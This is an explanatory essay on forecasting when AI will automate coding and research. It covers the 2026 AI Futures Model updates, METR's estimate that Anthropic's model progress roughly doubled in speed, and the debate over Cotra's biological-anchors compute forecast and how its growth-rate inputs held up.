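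| How much AI already speeds up research | Conflicting evidence from surveys and experiments |

The forecasters wrote that data supported only some of the values, and called the rest "intuitive guesses". Some of these guesses greatly affect the forecast. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI would automate all coding in 2029. Replacing the upward curve with a plain exponential moved the date to 2034, and using the faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

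Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether research taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI has taken over all the research, with compute held fixed and coding no longer improving, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last in the model's median case, so progress does not run away. In 38 per cent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

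The new model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the AI 2027 model did, in December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. About two of those years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model did not properly account for diminishing returns. The forecasters said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new data had.

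By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they conceded that it was unclear which time horizon would mean full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They added two other ways to set that point: company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. But the starting uplift was uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people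 who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey of employees at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the average was 4. With the other estimates unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 puts full automation in May 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. In their overall forecasts, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

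### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave outsiders their best evidence on whether the loop was running. Over eleven weeks, a small team studied internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

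METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This is consistent with reinforcement learning starting the speed-up and AI assistance then continuing it, but doesn't prove that this happened.

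The estimate of a doubling depends on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale, since the main published measure is an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Mowshowitz accepted METR's conclusion but noted that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

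Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. The redactions include the team's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Readers can therefore check some of the evidence that progress sped up, but very little of the evidence about what caused it.

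Cotra used a causal model to work out what METR's figure would imply inside the company. Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, then

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute grows as before, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raised this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her figure roughly matches the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff had informally reported. Comparing the two applies Valentine's test of recovering one variable from the others. The match is only modest support, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and the equal weighting of labour and compute is an assumption.

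Separating the steps of the loop also shows which steps METR's result bears on. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, did this in *Updates from METR report* (2026). If progress doubled because labour grew while compute kept growing at its old pace, a shortage of compute for experiments can't have been a tight limit so far, though it could still become one later. Davidson concluded that AI would automate its own research sooner than expected, but that a runaway acceleration afterwards "could go either way".

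On 10 November, the AI Futures forecasters went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), estimating from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4 per cent, and the speed-up came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. The December 2025 revision had corrected real faults in the old model, but by reducing the early effect of AI on research it had moved the forecast away from what METR later estimated.

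All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. AI meets their definition when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, and the others had expected it later. The forecasters also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

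The new dates came partly from simple extrapolations. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The forecasters also kept only those simulations from their existing model in which AI's speed-up matched METR's estimate. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, or somewhat later if the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

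The February date deserves less confidence than the model's detail might suggest. It comes from combinations of settings that the forecasters had considered very unlikely three months earlier, and they were not sure which of their assumptions had been wrong.

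## The dispute over compute-based AI timelines

The AI Futures Model centres on effective compute, which was also the main quantity in the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Ajeya Cotra prepared that forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funded work on AI risk. Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies ran at once. Most people in the dispute use "transformative AI" (TAI) and "AGI" interchangeably, although TAI is defined by its effects and AGI by its abilities.

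### From the brain to a date

Nobody knew how much compute a transformative model would need, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Her central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. She raised this to 10¹⁶ for an artificial network, to allow for the limits of 2020 designs. Existing networks had a fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters, the numbers a network learns. That ratio implied about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

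The compute needed for training is then

training compute = F × H × D

Here F is the number of operations per second of experience, and D is the number of pieces of feedback the model needs. Studies of how data needs grow with network size suggested a D of about 10¹³. H, the "effective horizon", is how many seconds of experience go into each piece of feedback, which is roughly how much it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. H may be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but it could be years for a skill whose results take years to appear. It differs from METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished model can do.

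With F at 10¹⁶ and D at 10¹³, training takes 10²⁹ × H operations. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her distribution for the total centred on about 10³⁰ × H. If H is 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, that comes to 3 × 10³⁴ operations. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

This calculation supplied three of her six "anchors", one each for short, medium and long horizons. The other three relied on different comparisons with biology. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, gives these medians:

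| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | Brain's computing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
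| Evolution | All neural activity since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra gave the three network anchors a combined 65 per cent of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10 per cent each, and the lifetime anchor 5 per cent. She reserved the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends, each of which would eventually level off. Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Cotra then calculated the chance, for each year, that someone could afford the compute needed to train a transformative model. This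 chance reached 10 per cent in 2031, 50 per cent in 2052 (a median Cotra rounded to 2050) and about 78 per cent by 2100.

The model combines a causal claim with trend extrapolation. Its central claim is that enough effective compute will produce transformative AI, but its inputs are past trends extended until they reach a ceiling, with no explanation of why algorithms improve.

An early commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's 2020 post introducing her model, compared it to a climate model and its rivals to people who extend a chart of past temperatures. The commenter argued that someone who thought data was the real bottleneck could still use the model by entering a higher compute requirement. The climate comparison fits the model's structure better than its contents. Much of a climate model's behaviour comes from known physics, whereas Cotra's compute requirement was a weighted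 average of estimates based on analogies, and in that respect her model was a much more careful version of "Moore's law hence AI".

### Estimating the requirement without a design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticized this step in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). Yudkowsky argued that brains and machines use computation differently, so the amount a brain uses reveals little about how much a machine needs. In 1988, Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI for 2010–2020. Yudkowsky argued that even if Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power correctly, he could not have known what people would be able to build with that much. He saw the same weakness in Cotra's parameters, because the first AGI might not be the kind of system they described.

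Yudkowsky also thought the method would predict dates that were too late. He argued that if existing techniques would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones in the three decades before then. He also pointed out that 2050 was thirty years after the report, and forecasters are said to always predict that AI is thirty years away.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the method was useful for bounding the date of AI's arrival but was never meant to pinpoint it. He argued that training a gigantic network is a brute-force way to build AI. By the time someone can afford it, somebody will have built AI that way or more cheaply, so the date it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit. A new paradigm could only bring AI sooner. In response to the suspicion about the thirty-year estimate, he noted that his own median was forty years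 away and that other people who had used the report got fifteen years or less.

An upper limit of this kind exists only if the brute-force route works, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT, trained in the same way, would stop improving at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that a design similar to GPT had a strong chance of leading to transformative AI.

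Nobody has run the experiment Yudkowsky described, because developers changed both the design and the training as they scaled up. Still, language models descended from GPT-3 can now do software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, and they went on improving well after GPT-4. This favours Karnofsky on whether the route could work, but it is weaker evidence about the date. He defended the method by treating its date in the 2050s as a limit, which is compatible with AI arriving in 2028 but is a weaker claim than Cotra made. She had offered her figures as a rough central estimate, with bottlenecks such as data and regulation offsetting the chance of a route needing less compute. Readers who took 2050 as the most likely time were using it as she intended.

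The size of the compute requirement also matters more than some defenders allow. The short and long horizons differ by five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which would take nine years to cross at the rate of growth Cotra expected. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that the choice of horizon matters little compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. He also wrote that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

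One LessWrong reply to Alexander disputed the idea that the errors would cancel out. An estimate built from several rough guesses can be quite good. If five inputs are each off by about a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of a little under five. But this works only when every guess has some connection to the truth. The evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, and the commenter saw no reason why worms should bear on how much compute it takes to train an AI. If the reasoning behind the other anchors was no sounder, averaging them would not help.

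### Reading the growth rates off past data

By 2026, forecasters could compare Cotra's trends with what had happened. Alexander relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked a later version of Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of 10.7.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
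| Physical compute in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The expected figure for physical compute is implied by the other two. The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence, because physical compute alone grew as much as Cotra had expected from all sources combined.

A simple sum shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the middle of Cotra's range was near 10³⁵, so the gap was twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time needed to cross it is

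years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

| Assumption | g | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's expected growth | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Counting from 2020, the corrected rates bring the crossing forward from about 2042 to 2032. The correction to algorithmic progress alone accounts for most of the change. The 2042 date is earlier than Cotra's median partly because she assumes that growth slows down. After 2025, her doubling times for spending, prices and algorithms imply combined growth of only about 2.5 times a year.

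Cotra came close on the other trends (the price of compute and companies' willingness to spend), and so predicted the enormous build-out of data centres in the following years. Her main omission was that developers would also run their chips for longer on each model.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of six image-recognition models. In that study, the compute needed to match the 2012 model fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate in her forecast because she thought researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, and such a model might need advances on several fronts at once.

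Continuing the measured trend unchanged would have done better. Halving every 16 months is a gain of 1.7 times a year, and using that figure instead of 1.3 in the simple calculation cuts the wait from 21.6 years to 18. Part of the error therefore came from the causal reasoning Cotra added to the trend, but most of it came from the trend itself. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching an old image classifier was easy by then, and most of the savings had already been made, while far more remained to be gained at the frontier of AI.

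Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noted this and complained that a complicated-looking forecast rested on a few loosely estimated numbers, though he mainly criticised its reliance on Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for some of its most important rates. A range for algorithmic progress would have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

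Alexander finds this somewhat encouraging, since correcting one or two inputs produces a forecast that would have looked prescient. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI helping with AI research, gave a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into it, the date became 2030.

That is a fair defence of the model's structure, but Crox had the benefit of hindsight, and no one has yet checked the 2030 date against events. Alexander calls the original forecast about twenty years too late because current forecasts are that much earlier. Anyone can measure the errors in the growth rates, but the 2052 median looks badly late mainly because AI is already so capable. Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 by 2022.

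### Whether a new method broke the trend

Yudkowsky had expected a paradigm change that could not be measured as a steady gain in efficiency, much as no amount of effort would have produced an aeroplane a few years before people knew how to build one. Alexander judged that no such change had happened by 2026. Scaling had kept producing fairly predictable gains. Alexander counted two changes in trend in the history of AI, and Cotra's data already included the first, a jump in the size of training runs around 2010.

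The second came in 2024 with test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers. Alexander thought its effect was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, and noted that it affected something Cotra was not measuring.

The LessWrong user who wrote the reply took the opposite view, arguing that GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress must therefore have come from something else, the user reasoned, and test-time compute was the obvious candidate. The user conceded that this was a smaller change than the arrival of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, but argued that it altered the relation between training compute and performance, on which Cotra's forecast depended.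 Another LessWrong user defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon gets expensive, in some cases more so than hiring a person, so it can't replace further growth in training for long.

Ho and colleagues found that the rate of improvement on their capability scale nearly doubled in 2024. They described reasoning models as a paradigm shift, and every model that advanced their frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The rate of improvement for Anthropic's models also doubled, but in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggested that both companies had gained from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, Anthropic about a year later. If so, some of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI's help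 with research came from this older technique.

Alexander and his critic disagree partly about what counts as a paradigm shift. Reasoning models are still neural networks, trained first on text, so they are not the replacement for deep learning that Yudkowsky had in mind. But they did change the slope, and no one could have derived the timing or size of that change from Cotra's trends. Her framework can accommodate the change afterwards, because it counts a higher score for the same training compute as algorithmic progress, whether the gain came from a better network, cleaner data or longer reasoning. Almost any invention that still involved training would therefore fit the framework, which makes it easy to conclude that no paradigm shift has occurred.

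### The term that nobody explains

The same accounting is how researchers measure algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues start from

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is everything else. They estimate k from families of models that Meta trained at different sizes with the same recipe, because within a family only the compute changes. The average is 0.168. Among leading models, b rises by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

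e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. That is twice the rate in Alexander's comparison, and it is very uncertain. One family of models implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement, which leaves more of it to b.

The researchers subtract what they can attribute to compute and call the remainder "algorithmic progress," but nothing in the equation describes an algorithm. The largest term in the causal model is therefore itself an unexplained trend.

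Compute and algorithmic progress also can't be cleanly separated, because some techniques help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a network design that saves 10 per cent at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A researcher who compared an era of small runs with an era of large ones would credit the whole gain to algorithms, though most of it would not have occurred without the extra compute. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. It is a bigger problem for estimates that span many years.

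In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

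Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Josh You of Epoch AI put Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But much of a company's compute is used for experiments and serving customers, while Cotra's model counts only the final training run.

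Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula much like the one Cotra applied to METR's figures, with slightly more weight on labour:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and compute stays fixed, progress rises by a factor of 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute so that the new labour has enough to use, progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to do this, and that accounting for it cuts AI's share of the company's acceleration from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. Like the AI Futures Model, this approach models what drives progress, whereas Cotra's 2020 report gave only a rate, but the exponents on labour and compute are hard to measure.

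Meanwhile the size of the unexplained term decides how far AI has come on Cotra's own scale. A model trained in 2026 on 10²⁶ operations is worth more than that in 2020 terms, because six years of better algorithms have made each operation go further:

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Equivalent in 2020 operations |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times, as Cotra expected | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times, as in Alexander's comparison | 7 × 10²⁸ |
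| 6 times, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 5 × 10³⁰ |

At the lowest rate, such a model falls short of even the lifetime anchor. At the highest rate, it is well past the lifetime anchor and within two orders of magnitude of the short-horizon anchor. If progress had been 50 times a year, the top of the range that Ho and colleagues give, the model would already have passed the medium-horizon anchor. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, the date alone would not show whether Cotra had set the compute requirement too high or the rate of algorithmic progress too low.
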